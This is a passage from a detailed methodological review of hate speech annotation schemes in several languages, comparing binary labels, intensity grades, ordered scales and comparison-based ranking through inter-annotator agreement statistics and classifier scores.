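
The baseline is 0.27 for the binary labels but 0.62 for the ranking with a cut point of 0, even though the classifier has learned nothing. The table compares this baseline with the published results.

| Labels | F1 on hateful tweets | F1 if every tweet is called hateful | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.354 | 0.274 | 0.627 |
| Scale, below −0.5 | 0.359 | 0.405 | 0.585 |
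| Scale, below −1.0 | 0.250 | 0.186 | 0.594 |
| Scale, below −1.5 | 0.047 | 0.070 | 0.512 |
| Ranking, above 0 | 0.599 | 0.618 | 0.644 |
| Ranking, above 0.25 | 0.439 | 0.407 | 0.635 |
| Ranking, above 0.5 | 0.281 | 0.226 | 0.601 |
| Ranking, above 0.75 | 0.060 | 0.074 | 0.518 |

The ranking's highest score on hateful tweets, 0.599, is below the baseline, as are three of the others. The binary labels exceed the baseline by the widest margin, 0.08.

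Macro F1 is harder to inflate, because a classifier that labels every tweet hateful scores zero on the other class. Such a classifier would have a macro F1 of only 0.31 at the loosest ranking cut point, so the trained classifier had clearly learned something. But macro F1 changes with class size. It falls from 0.644 to 0.518 as the cut point on the ranking moves from 0 to 0.75, although the annotators' answers stay the same. That drop is more than seven times the 0.017 by which the best ranking result exceeds the binary one. F1 therefore cannot be used to rank the schemes when they label different shares of tweets as hateful.

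A fairer comparison uses classes of nearly equal size. Counting tweets below −0.5 on the scale as hateful gives 1,014, and counting those above 0.25 in the ranking gives 1,020. With these cut points, the classifier did better on the ranking's labels, with a macro F1 of 0.635 against 0.585 and higher precision and recall on hateful tweets. At the strictest cut points, the classes are again similar in size, but the macro F1 scores are almost equal, at 0.512 and 0.518. The classifier found only about four of 145 hateful tweets with the scale's labels and six of 153 with the ranking's.

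No cut point on the ranking gives a class the same size as the binary one. At the closest, 0.5, the ranking has a macro F1 of 0.601, against 0.627 for the binary labels. Linear interpolation between the ranking's results at 0.25 and 0.5 gives a macro F1 of about 0.61 for a class the size of the binary one. The ranking's apparent advantage over the binary labels therefore comes from its looser cut points, which define a different class of tweets.

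The evidence that ranking beats the scale is stronger, but ranking may have done well because annotators considered each tweet more often. If three people judged each set, every tweet was judged 12 times in the ranking and three times on the scale. Averaging more judgements reduces random error, which makes labels easier to learn. To compare the formats fairly, researchers would need to give both the same number of judgements or the same budget.

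A higher score would not prove that the labels were more accurate, because the classifier was trained and tested on labels from the same scheme. If annotators marked every tweet containing a particular slur as hateful and no others, a classifier would learn the rule almost perfectly, even though the labels would miss all hate speech without the slur. A common test set, labelled carefully by people outside the three tasks, would have made the results easier to compare.

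### Later work on comparing texts

Hada and colleagues give another reason to prefer comparisons. After reading many highly offensive comments, annotators may stop noticing moderately offensive ones. They can probably still tell which of two comments is worse, even if neither seems very offensive any more.

But comparisons work less well when what they measure is rare, as Glenn and colleagues found with workplace bias. In a larger collection from the same source, only 452 of 4,224 sentences contained bias. If none of the four sentences in a set is biased, annotators still have to choose a most biased one, and their choices may be close to random. The Italian tweets probably had a milder form of this problem. If the 15.9% of tweets with a "yes" majority were distributed at random, about half the sets contained none of them. The tweets in those sets still varied from friendly to hostile, so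 the choices gave some information, but not directly about where hate speech begins.

Several recent studies use language models to make the comparisons, which reduces the cost. Akben and Satko (2025), in *Advancing Harmful Content Detection in Organizational Research*, had a model compare texts in a tournament and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. This worked better than ordinary prompting on one dataset of hate speech and one of microaggressions. *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (2025) also uses models to pick the more harmful of two texts, but allows "none" as an answer. That option could also help human annotators when nothing in a set is hateful. These results measure how well models match existing labels, so they do not show that people agree more when they compare texts.

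Fijavž, Pollak and Bajt (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, plan to reduce human annotators' work by using software to select the most informative comparisons. They want to measure benevolent sexism in Slovenian media and the portrayal of migrants as a threat in parliamentary debates. They argue for collecting continuous scores because these are easy to turn into two classes later, while the reverse is much harder. But as the Italian tweets show, researchers still need a reason for choosing one cut point over another.

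Researchers may also be able to get graded scores with less work. Glenn and colleagues calculated the share of their four annotators who found any bias in each sentence. This share correlated at 0.72 with the best-worst scores, so simple categories preserved much of the ranking as long as the researchers kept every annotator's answer. The test covered only 107 sentences, all of which at least one person had already flagged. Most of the Italian tweets had three annotators, so their share of "yes" votes can take only four values, but it still keeps more information than the majority vote.

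## Corpora that add an intensity grade to a yes-or-no label

In the three-way experiment with Italian tweets, annotators gave yes-or-no answers and grades in separate tasks. Other researchers have collected both from the same people at the same time. In the four corpora below, much of the information in the grade repeats the yes-or-no answer, and annotators' agreement on the rest is either low or unreported.

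### Italian tweets with five degrees of incitement

*An Italian Twitter Corpus of Hate Speech against Immigrants* (Sanguinetti, Poletto and colleagues, 2018) describes 6,009 tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma. The Maltese team chose not to copy this corpus's intensity grades. Four experts working in pairs labelled 3,154 of the tweets, and crowdworkers labelled the other 2,855.

The definition of hate speech is close to the one in the later binary task. A tweet must have both a target and an action, such as inciting hatred or dehumanising the target. The target can be one of the three groups or a person attacked as a member of one. Tweets that only contain offensive language do not count as hate speech.

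Annotators then graded the tweet's intensity.

| Degree | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No hate speech |
| 1 | No explicit incitement, but the author attributes a bad quality to the group |
| 2 | No explicit incitement, but the author dehumanises the group or presents its basic rights as unfair privileges |
| 3 | Explicit incitement to violence or discrimination, which the author justifies or wishes for without taking responsibility |
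| 4 | Explicit incitement by an author who calls for the action or offers to take part |

The criterion changes from one step to the next. Degrees 1 and 2 differ in what the author claims about the group, degrees 2 and 3 in how explicit the incitement is, and degrees 3 and 4 in the author's own role. The boundary between 0 and 1 is unclear because degree 1 consists largely of insults and stereotypes. One degree 1 tweet claims that migrants "can only show off their laziness". The same researchers had earlier used almost the same sentence to illustrate weak offensiveness, which does not count as hate speech without an action.

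The annotators also graded aggressiveness and offensiveness as absent, weak or strong, and marked irony and stereotypes as present or absent. Aggressiveness concerns the tweet author's intention, and offensiveness concerns the likely effect on the target. Of the hateful tweets, 72% contained a stereotype, 66% were aggressive, 51% were offensive and 11% were ironic.

### Experts and crowdworkers

| | Experts (Cohen's kappa) | Crowdworkers (Krippendorff's alpha) |
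|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Aggressiveness | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Offensiveness | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Irony | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Stereotype | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Intensity | 0.21 | 0.31 |

The experts' and crowdworkers' columns are not comparable because they use different coefficients and cover different tweets, though the crowdworkers seem to have agreed more than the experts on intensity and less on everything else. All the crowdworkers' tweets came from a batch that the researchers selected using words common in hateful tweets, while more than half of the experts' tweets came from an earlier sample. Two experts labelled each tweet, compared with at least three crowdworkers.

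The platform also screened the crowdworkers, who had to match the experts' answers on at least 65% of test tweets. Sanguinetti and colleagues applied this requirement only to the hate speech question, because too many people would have failed if it had covered all the questions. The screening may therefore have raised agreement on hate speech and its intensity, but would have had less effect on agreement about irony or stereotypes. Five people did more than 90% of the work, and some of their comments suggested that they had not read the definitions.

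### Why disagreement on hate speech carries over to intensity

Annotators must give an intensity of 0 if they answer "no" to hate speech and at least 1 if they answer "yes". Two annotators who disagree about whether a tweet is hate speech therefore also disagree about its intensity, and two who both answer "yes" can still choose different intensities.

Suppose two experts label 1,000 tweets and each calls 200 of them hate speech. With a kappa of 0.45, they disagree on 176 tweets and both call 112 hate speech. Suppose each also gives an intensity grade of 1 to 40% of the tweets they call hate speech, 2 to 40%, 3 to 10% and 4 to 10%. Kappa for intensity then depends on how many of the 112 tweets they give the same grade.

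| Same degree for the 112 tweets | Kappa for intensity |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.49 |
| As often as chance would predict (34%) | 0.28 |
| Never | 0.17 |

Even perfect agreement on the degree could not have raised kappa above 0.49. But disagreement about which tweets were hateful cannot alone explain the experts' value of 0.21. On these assumptions, they chose the same degree for only about 13% of the tweets they both considered hateful, which is well below chance. Even if the share of hateful tweets were doubled, choosing degrees at random would give a kappa of about 0.25, still higher than the experts' value.

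Agreement could fall below chance if one member of each pair consistently chose higher degrees than the other. The 0.21 may instead cover only tweets that the experts had already labelled as hateful. If so, the experts agreed slightly more than chance would predict, which is still poor. The researchers devised the degrees after examining the hateful tweets, and they do not state which tweets the figure includes.

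Sanguinetti and colleagues do not mention an ordinal distance for alpha, and their results suggest that they did not use one. With the label shares in the example, the ordinal distance between 0 and 1 is about 30 times the distance between 1 and 2, because so many labels are zeros. Disagreements about degree would hardly affect alpha, so alpha for intensity should have been close to or above the 0.38 for hate speech, but it was 0.31.

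### Taking responsibility for incitement

Sanguinetti and colleagues blame the low agreement on their guidelines. Because some degrees depend on whether the tweet's author takes responsibility, annotators gave more weight to the author's attitude than to the content. In a reply to the singer Milva, who had said she would have hosted migrants in her home town, one author asks for her address and offers to bring her "a dozen at least". Another author wants Islam outlawed, mosques destroyed and all Muslims deported. Under the guidelines, the reply to Milva is more intense because its author speaks in the first person.

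They propose a simpler scale, perhaps with only "weak" and "strong", and clearer distinctions between the levels. Clearer distinctions would deal with the two tweets above, but annotators have also had trouble with two-level scales. When Poletto, Stranisci and colleagues (2017), in *Hate Speech Annotation*, analysed the first 1,828 tweets of the same corpus, merging weak and strong into one level raised kappa from 0.18 to 0.43 for aggressiveness and from 0.32 to 0.37 for offensiveness. The students who labelled the Italian Facebook comments also had trouble separating weak from strong hate. In the three-way experiment that followed, the Turin researchers kept three negative levels but no longer asked whether the author took responsibility.

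The results only partly support the Maltese team's decision to leave out both intensity and aggressiveness. Intensity had the lowest agreement among the experts, but aggressiveness had the highest, at 0.48. That figure was probably calculated with weak and strong merged into one class, though, because Sanguinetti and colleagues quote the merged values when they summarise the earlier results.

### Turkish tweets with six categories and a free rating

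For *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification* (2025), Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu collected 11,021 Turkish tweets about refugees, the Israel–Palestine conflict, Greeks, ethnic and religious minorities, and LGBTQ+ people. Three annotators assigned each tweet to one or more of six categories, using guidelines that the researchers revised repeatedly. The annotators also rated the strength of the hate speech from 0 to 10, with almost no guidance.

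| Category | Mean strength |
|---|---|
| 0: No hate speech | 0.15 |
| 1: Exclusion or discrimination | 4.59 |
| 2: Exaggeration or generalisation | 4.94 |
| 3: Use of an identity as an insult | 5.01 |
| 4: Swearing, insults or dehumanisation | 5.81 |
| 5: Threats | 6.26 |

Mean strength jumps by 4.4 points between "no hate speech" and the mildest hateful category, then rises by only 1.7 points across the other five. The rating therefore clearly separates hateful tweets from others but hardly distinguishes between kinds of hate speech. Within each hateful category, ratings ranged from 0 to 10. Some threats may be much worse than others, or annotators may have used the scale differently. An agreement coefficient for strength would help distinguish these explanations, but Dehghan and colleagues report none.

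They also give no kappa or alpha for the categories, only "disagreement rates" of about 10% with two classes, 12% with four and 13% with six. These rates appear in a passage about tweets without a clear majority, so they probably count only ties. If so, they leave out every tweet on which two annotators outvoted the third. The rates cannot show that going from two classes to six lowers agreement by only three points.

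### How the rule for ties changes the label

When categories tie for the most votes, Dehghan and colleagues try four ways of choosing the final label. Three treat the category numbers as an ordered scale and take the minimum, maximum or rounded mean of the tied categories. The fourth picks one of the tied categories at random. For example, if three annotators label the same tweet "no hate speech" (0), "exclusion" (1) and "insults" (4), the minimum is 0, the maximum is 4 and the rounded mean is 2.

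| Rule | Final label |
|---|---|
| Six categories, minimum | No hate speech |
| Six categories, mean | Exaggeration or generalisation |
| Six categories, maximum | Insults |
| Two classes, majority vote | Hate speech |

The mean of 0, 1 and 4 rounds to 2, a category that none of the three annotators chose. The minimum rule labels the tweet harmless, although two of the three considered it hateful. Dehghan and colleagues avoid this contradiction in their two-class labels by collapsing each annotator's answers into the two classes before counting votes.

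Another weakness of their basic formula is that it counts every category an annotator ticks as a separate vote. If two people choose "no hate speech" and the third ticks generalisation, insults and threats, the formula labels the tweet hate speech by three votes to two. They also test a weighted version that prevents this by dividing one vote among all the categories a person ticks.

To compare the rules, they trained BERT models on the resulting labels. With two classes, the minimum rule gave the highest macro F1, 0.906, on test tweets where the annotators had been unanimous. On a test set that also included majority decisions, it scored 0.822, compared with 0.841 for the best rule. The minimum and mean rules gave identical two-class scores, presumably because the mean of 0 and 1 was rounded down to 0.

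The strength ratings contained some information that a binary label lacks. One model learned to predict each tweet's mean strength, and the researchers converted its predictions into yes-or-no answers. These answers were correct for 79.4% of the tweets, compared with 78.3% for a model trained only on binary labels derived from the same ratings. Combining the two models raised accuracy to 80.0%. The gains are small, and the researchers do not report whether they exceed random variation between training runs.

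Dehghan and colleagues suggest that models did worse on strength than on the categories because the categories had better guidelines. The rules for combining annotations may also explain the gap, because they left more disputed tweets in the strength task. A tweet counted as hateful if its mean strength exceeded 0.5, so a single rating of 2 was enough even if the other two annotators gave it 0. The category labels usually depended on a majority, and their test sets excluded ties.

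### Severity ratings for misogyny in Swedish

In *BiaSWE*, Kukk, Petrelli and colleagues (2025) asked seven experts to label 450 posts from the Swedish forum Flashback, with two to four experts per post. The experts decided whether a post contained hate speech and, if so, whether it was misogynistic. If it was, they chose one of five types of misogyny and rated its severity from 1 to 10. The researchers gave no criteria for severity because they regard it as a matter of individual perception.

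According to the published counts, the experts labelling a post were unanimous about hate speech for 334 posts (74%) and about misogyny for 346 (77%). They seldom gave the same severity rating, but in 91% of cases the highest and lowest ratings were no more than three points apart.

The 91% covers only the 185 posts that at least two experts judged misogynistic. It leaves out another 58 posts on which the experts disagreed, because only one expert judged them misogynistic and there was no second rating to compare.

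A gap of three points is also wide on this scale. Two people who pick numbers from 1 to 10 at random will be within three points of each other 58% of the time. If they pick from only five neighbouring numbers, such as 4 to 8, the figure is 92%. The Swedish result could mean that the experts recognised the same differences in severity, or only that they avoided the ends of the scale. It is weak evidence of agreement without the distribution of the ratings or a chance-corrected coefficient.

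### Sexism in an Austrian newspaper's forums

In a corpus of Austrian newspaper comments built by Krenn and colleagues, alpha was higher on a five-point scale of sexism (0.64, with an ordinal distance) than on a yes-or-no label (0.59). *GermEval2024 Shared Task* (Gross, Petrak and colleagues, 2024) describes the corpus, which has 7,984 comments from the forums of *Der Standard*. Ten annotators, seven of them forum moderators, used detailed guidelines to decide whether each comment was sexist. They gave comments that were not sexist a 0 and graded sexist ones from 1 to 4 by how uncomfortable they felt reading them.

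The higher value for the five levels probably means that when annotators disagreed about whether a comment was sexist, those who said "yes" usually considered it mild. It does not show that they found five levels easier than two, because only the ordinal coefficient treats near misses as smaller disagreements. Dehghan and colleagues cite the same corpus as an example of large disagreement, especially over the degree of sexism. This can be consistent with the higher value, because an ordinal alpha gives little weight to confusion among the higher levels if most labels are 0.

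Gross and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the annotators' ratings. Three annotators labelled at least 95% of the corpus and the other seven labelled between 16% and 49%, so some of these differences may come from which comments each person rated. With thousands of ratings, even small differences can be statistically significant.

The organisers derived binary labels in three ways, counting a comment as sexist if at least one, a majority or all of its annotators scored it above 0. This choice can matter a lot, as in the Swedish data, where 243 of the 450 posts (54%) are misogynistic if one expert is enough, but only 139 (31%) if all the experts have to agree.

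### Whether the degree is worth collecting

The clearest evidence that a degree adds information comes from the Turkish models, but they improved by only about one percentage point. In the Italian corpus, the degree also overlaps with other attributes. Most tweets with explicit incitement were strongly aggressive, and nearly all the hateful tweets without aggressiveness were at degrees 1 and 2. A moderator looking for calls for violence could get much of the same information from the question about aggressiveness.

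Adding an intensity grade need not make the yes-or-no label less reliable, since researchers can still use that label alone, as the Turin researchers did for the EVALITA competition. But the extra question could affect how annotators answer the yes-or-no question. The experts' kappa for hate speech was 0.54 on the first Italian tweets, before the researchers added intensity, and 0.45 in the later analysis. The guidelines and the mix of tweets had also changed, so the extra question may not have caused the drop.

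The main drawback of an intensity grade is that it may be unreliable. The grade is most useful for distinguishing among hateful texts, but the Italian experts agreed least when grading those texts, and none of the other three teams reports a chance-corrected coefficient for them. Until researchers measure agreement separately for texts that annotators already agree are hateful, an average of several people's ratings is a safer guide to severity than any one person's grade.

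## Four ordered levels in Slovenian, Italian and English comments

When annotators give a yes-or-no label and then a degree, their agreement on the degree partly repeats their agreement on the label. A single ordered scale avoids this because each annotator gives only one answer, which researchers can then analyse in several ways. *Handling Disagreement in Hate Speech Modelling* (Kralj Novak, Scantamburlo and colleagues, 2022) used a four-level scale for more than 180,000 comments and tweets in three languages. Krippendorff's alpha with an ordinal distance was about 0.60, and it hardly changed when the researchers collapsed the scale into "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

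### The scale and the datasets

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | Nothing inappropriate, offensive or violent |
| Inappropriate | Obscene or vulgar words with no particular target |
| Offensive | Offensive generalisations, contempt, dehumanisation or indirect offensive remarks |
| Violent | Threatening, wishing for or calling for physical violence against a target, or denying or glorifying war crimes |

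Annotators who chose "offensive" or "violent" also picked a target. The options included migrants, Islamophobia and sexism, as well as politics, the media and individuals, so an offensive comment is not necessarily hate speech. A binary hate speech label in the usual sense would have to be derived from both the target and the level.

The English and Italian comments were posted on YouTube videos about Covid-19, and annotators read them within their discussion threads. The Slovenian tweets covered all topics, and annotators saw each one in isolation. Two people labelled each item. For the training sets, the researchers used simple classifiers to find about twice as many violent comments as a random sample would contain. The evaluation sets were random samples from a later period.

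| | English | Italian | Slovenian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training items | 51,655 | 59,870 | 50,000 |
| Evaluation items | 10,759 | 10,536 | 10,000 |
| Four levels: percent agreement | 78% | 78% | 79% |
| Four levels: ordinal alpha | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Acceptable or not: percent agreement | 80% | 82% | 81% |
| Acceptable or not: alpha | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Violent or not: percent agreement | 98% | 98% | 99% |
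| Violent or not: alpha | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Percent agreement rises by two to four points at the first cut point and by about 20 points at the second. Alpha changes by no more than 0.02, except for a drop of 0.06 on violent English comments. All the alphas are below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. The figures compare different ways of counting the same answers. They don't show how asking a direct yes-or-no question would affect agreement, because nobody asked these annotators one.

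### Annotators compared with themselves and with models

Kralj Novak and colleagues used the same measures to compare annotators with each other, with themselves and with software. To test self-agreement, annotators labelled some Slovenian tweets twice. *Evolution of topics and hate speech in retweet network communities*, which uses the same tweets, reports that 5,981 were labelled this way. Annotators chose the same label both times in 88% of cases, with an alpha of 0.79.

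Annotators contradicted themselves on 12% of tweets and each other on 21%. Stable differences between their thresholds cannot explain why one annotator labels the same tweet differently the second time. Some of the disagreement between annotators is probably the same kind of inconsistency. The 12% may understate this inconsistency, since annotators could have remembered some of their earlier labels.

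The models learned from both labels, even when these conflicted. They agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. On the evaluation sets, alpha between model and annotators was 0.60 for English, 0.58 for Italian and 0.57 for Slovenian. *Multilingual Hate Speech Modeling by Leveraging Inter-Annotator Disagreement*, a later study of the same data by Grigor, Evkoski and Kralj Novak, gives the annotators' own alphas on these sets as 0.58, 0.57 and 0.57.

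Kralj Novak and colleagues conclude that agreement between annotators limits what a model can achieve. This limit is a useful guide but not a strict one. A model that gives each comment the label annotators most often choose can match each annotator more often than two annotators match each other, because only the annotators make random mistakes. One of Grigor and colleagues' models slightly exceeded the annotators' alpha on the Italian comments (0.583 against 0.570).

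The models did much worse on violent comments. When one annotator called a comment violent, the other agreed 55% of the time in English and 62% in Italian and Slovenian. The models' equivalent F1 scores on the evaluation sets were 0.30 in English, 0.39 in Italian and 0.26 in Slovenian. Neither overall alpha nor percent agreement showed this weakness. Percent agreement on whether a comment was violent was 99%, but a model that never predicted violence would have scored about as well.

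Kralj Novak and colleagues attribute the gap between models and annotators to a shortage of violent training examples. Differences between the samples may also have contributed, because the annotators' figures come largely from the training data, where violence was more common. On the training sets, the models' alpha for "violent or not" was 0.45 in English and 0.51 in Italian, much closer to the annotators' 0.54 and 0.61. In Slovenian it was only 0.24, so the samples cannot explain the gap there.

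### Three alphas from one table

A constructed example shows how the choice of distance and the collapse affect alpha. Two annotators label 100 comments as follows.

| First annotator | Second: acceptable | Second: inappropriate | Second: offensive | Second: violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 50 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Inappropriate | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Offensive | 7 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| Violent | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

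They agree on 70 comments and disagree on 30.

| How the labels are counted | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four unordered classes (nominal) | 0.30 | 0.568 | 0.47 |
| Acceptable or not | 0.20 | 0.482 | 0.59 |
| Four ordered levels (ordinal) | 1,947 | 5,141 | 0.62 |

Nominal alpha is the lowest because all 30 disagreements count in full, including 16 between neighbouring levels. Collapsing the three upper levels into one removes ten of them. This lowers observed disagreement by a third but expected disagreement by only 15%, so alpha rises.

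The ordinal distance between two levels depends on how many of the 200 labels lie at and between them. It is 11,025 between "acceptable" and "offensive", 18,225 between "acceptable" and "violent", and only 900 between "offensive" and "violent". Confusions between "acceptable" and "violent" make up 21% of the expected disagreement, but the annotators never confused the two. This is the main reason ordinal alpha is so much higher than nominal alpha.

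If a researcher compared the ordinal alpha of 0.62 with an alpha of 0.59 from a direct binary label, agreement would appear 0.03 higher under the graded scheme. However, the same graded labels also give an alpha of 0.59 when collapsed into binary ones.

In the real data, the nominal, ordinal and binary alphas are much closer together. Grigor and colleagues list how many labels of each level the combined training sets contain, and how many remain after removing every item the annotators disagreed on. These counts give a nominal alpha of about 0.58, just below the ordinal and binary values. The three are close because most disagreements were between "acceptable" and "offensive", which all three methods count heavily. With these label shares, the ordinal alpha counts confusing "offensive" with "violent" only about a seventh as much as confusing "acceptable" with "offensive". An alpha of 0.60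 therefore barely measures whether annotators can tell contempt from a call for violence.

The distance mattered more in an earlier project on Facebook comments about migrants and LGBT people, which was one of the sources of the four-level scheme. In *The FRENK Datasets of Socially Unacceptable Discourse in Slovene and English*, Ljubešić, Fišer and Erjavec (2019) used six types and calculated alpha both ways from the same labels.

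| Comments | Nominal alpha | Ordinal alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Slovene, migrants | 0.499 | 0.595 |
| Slovene, LGBT | 0.500 | 0.590 |
| English, migrants | 0.436 | 0.516 |
| English, LGBT | 0.357 | 0.444 |

### Whether "inappropriate" is a step towards "offensive"

An ordinal alpha assumes that the levels form a single order, from least to most hateful. The second level, "inappropriate", fits this order poorly. It includes swearing about the weather, while a comment that calmly describes a minority as inferior is at the third level even if it contains no vulgar words. The second and third levels differ in whether there is a target, and the third and fourth in whether there is violence. The FRENK annotators' decision tree also mixes criteria. They first looked for a target, and considered whether the language was unacceptable in itself only if they found none.

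The evidence offered for a single order is that ordinal alpha was higher than nominal alpha. Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak (2022), in *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech*, found this in every round of labelling and concluded that annotators perceive the classes as ordered. But in the constructed table, ordinal alpha is higher even when the levels are in the wrong order. If "inappropriate" and "offensive" swap places on the scale, ordinal alpha falls only from 0.62 to 0.60, still far above the nominal 0.47. A higher ordinal alpha shows that annotators seldom confuse the ends of the scale, but it is weak evidence of where a rare level belongs.

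Grigor and colleagues' counts provide a more direct test. The annotators disagreed on about 35,700 training items. The conflicting labels included about 62,900 of "acceptable" or "offensive" but only 8,500 of "inappropriate" or "violent". Even if all 8,500 conflicted with an "acceptable" or "offensive" label, the remaining 54,400 or so must have conflicted with each other. At least 76% of the disagreements were therefore between "acceptable" and "offensive", skipping the level between them. Chance would give about 79%, because these two levels account for 94% of all labels. "Inappropriate" is too rare to work as a step between them, wherever it belongs in the order.

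The place of "inappropriate" in the order matters when the four levels are collapsed into two. When Kralj Novak and colleagues ran their Italian model on 1.27 million YouTube comments, it classed about 227,000 as unacceptable, of which 22% were "inappropriate". In the English comments, the share was 3.5%. A cut point just above "acceptable" would count the "inappropriate" comments as hate speech, although they target nobody. A cut between "inappropriate" and "offensive" would fit most definitions of hate speech better, but the paper gives no agreement figures for it.

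### Disagreement in the middle of the scale

The last column of the training counts shows chance-corrected agreement between annotators on each level, treated as a yes-or-no label against all the others.

| Level | Share of labels | Other annotator chose the same level | Alpha against all other levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 59% | 84% | 0.61 |
| Inappropriate | 3% | 48% | 0.47 |
| Offensive | 35% | 71% | 0.56 |
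| Violent | 2% | 60% | 0.60 |

"Violent" appears less reliable than "offensive" in the third column because it is so rare. After correction for chance, agreement is higher at both ends of the scale than in the middle. "Inappropriate" has the lowest agreement by either measure, and annotators who saw the same Slovenian tweet twice repeated that label only 62% of the time.

*Online hate ratings vary by extremes* (Salminen and others, 2019), which the Maltese team cites, found a similar pattern in 5,665 crowd ratings of 1,133 comments. Agreement was highest for the less hateful comments and lowest for moderately hateful ones. Salminen and others suggest that comments at the extremes need fewer annotators, and that models should use the distribution of ratings instead of the average. An average of 2.5 on a four-point scale could mean that everyone found a comment moderately hateful, or that half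 the annotators gave it a 1 and half a 4.

The HateXplain test posts show the same pattern. Muhumuza and colleagues found that annotators disagreed on 67.9% of posts with the majority label "offensive", 50.5% of those labelled "hate speech" and 35.5% of those labelled "normal".

However, position on the scale alone could produce much of this pattern. An annotator can rate an offensive post too high or too low, but a normal post only too high and a hateful post only too low. Suppose each annotator is equally likely to err by one level in any available direction. If such errors alone explained the 35.5% disagreement on normal posts, the same error rate would produce 61% disagreement on offensive posts. The 50.5% for hateful posts would imply 80%. The observed 67.9% lies between these two figures, so offensive posts could be the most disputed without being especially ambiguous.

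A post adds disagreement to a derived binary label only if its ratings fall on both sides of the cut point. Agreement will therefore be highest when few texts lie close to the cut. HateXplain has no such cut point, because it has only three levels and every cut borders the disputed middle level, "offensive". A cut between "normal" and "offensive" leaves 545 of the 950 disputed test posts in dispute, and a cut between "offensive" and "hate speech" leaves at least 405. A researcher who needs two classes could ask more people to rate the middle posts, or report results with those posts counted each way.

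The second option can change a dataset a lot. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) had three people label each of 600 English tweets "yes", "no" or "unsure". Hate speech made up 27% of the tweets when borderline cases were counted as negative, 50% when they were decided by majority and 64% when they were counted as positive. The study coded "unsure" as 0.5 to calculate an alpha of 0.54. Like the assumption about "inappropriate", this treats the label as a point between "no" and "yes", but an annotator may be unsure either because a tweet is mildly hateful or because its meaning is unclear.

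### Weighted coefficients and the number of levels

Weighting does not make scales of different lengths comparable. Linearly weighted kappa is an average over all cut points, so merging two neighbouring levels removes one cut point. In the constructed table, weighted kappa is 0.56 with four levels. Merging "inappropriate" with "offensive" raises it to 0.58, while merging "inappropriate" with "acceptable" lowers it to 0.53. This second merge also lowers ordinal alpha from 0.62 to 0.57, even though the annotators' answers have not changed.

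This complicates the comparison in MexHat, a set of Mexican video clips. Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante report a "linear Kappa" of 0.416 with three classes and 0.514 when they divide hate speech by target, but they do not explain how they applied the weights to the target groups.

The published counts allow a partial check of the reported kappa values. The two annotators disagreed on about 466 of the 1,378 clips, and the more serious label became final in those cases. Both annotators must therefore have chosen "no negative content" for all 640 clips with that final label. If the 466 disagreements were all between the three main classes, an unweighted Fleiss-type kappa would be between 0.33 and 0.38, so the reported 0.416 is plausible as a linearly weighted value. For the finer classes, the unweighted kappa could not exceed about 0.39, so the reported 0.514 must result from the weights or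 a different selection of clips.

Agreement in MexHat also depended heavily on harmless clips. The two annotators disagreed on 63% of the 738 clips that at least one of them found offensive or hateful.

### Showing annotators the surrounding discussion

Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak tested whether the four-level labels become more consistent when annotators can read the discussion around a comment. Ten experienced annotators labelled 10,759 English YouTube comments, first in their threads and then, two weeks later, in isolation and in random order. Two people labelled each comment in each round, and nobody saw the same comment twice.

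The researchers calculated each annotator's ordinal alpha with the other nine. The median was 0.617 with the discussion and 0.582 without it, and eight of the ten annotators agreed more with the others when they had the discussion. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.014). It was larger for replies (0.600 with the discussion and 0.548 without) than for comments that started a thread (0.617 and 0.607).

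Agreement dropped more for replies than for opening comments in the round without context, which suggests that the missing discussion was at least part of the cause. That round came second, so fatigue could also have lowered agreement, as Vella Muskat suspected in the Maltese test, but fatigue should have affected both kinds of comment about equally.

Context also changed the labels. The share of "acceptable" labels rose from 71.6% to 74.1% when annotators could not see the thread, and they were especially likely to miss violent comments. Across the two rounds, 62 pairs of labels for the same comment were "violent" with context and "acceptable" without it, while only 23 were the reverse. One comment, on a video of the US president meeting members of Congress, said it was a "good time to disinfect the room with a bomb". Both annotators who knew what the video showed chose "violent", and both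 who saw only the comment chose "acceptable".

The gain of 0.035 from context is less than half the difference between nominal and ordinal alpha in the FRENK data. It is also small compared with the differences between individual annotators, whose alphas ranged from 0.507 to 0.708 even when they could read the whole thread.

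## Nested schemes: agreement on target, type and violence after hate has been found

Unlike an ordered scale, a nested scheme lets annotators who see no hate skip the later questions, so a researcher measuring agreement on those questions has to decide which comments to count. Conditional agreement counts only the comments that annotators already agreed were hateful. The alternative is to count every comment and treat a skipped question as a "no". The two methods can give very different agreement scores for the same answers.

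### Violent and non-violent hate on Twitter

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Fleiss' kappa was 0.50 for labelling tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, while Cohen's kappa for labelling hateful tweets as violent or non-violent averaged 0.67 across eight languages. This suggests that annotators agree more easily on violence than on hate, although the two figures cover very different sets of tweets.

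Three trained native speakers labelled each of 540,000 tweets, 45,000 for each of the eight languages and for each of four countries where most tweets are in English. The first author then reviewed every tweet that at least one of them had called hateful. Only tweets with a majority for "hate" went on to the second question, which two annotators answered. There were 2,031 such tweets, fewer than four in every thousand, with between 84 and 314 per language or country. A tweet that only one of the three annotators found hateful normally has no label for violence.

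The average also hides large differences between samples.

| Sample | Hate, offensive or neutral (Fleiss) | Violent or non-violent (Cohen) | Tweets behind the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 0.43 | 0.79 | 84 |
| French | 0.51 | 0.79 | 314 |
| Spanish | 0.36 | 0.45 | 199 |
| India | 0.63 | 0.61 | 294 |
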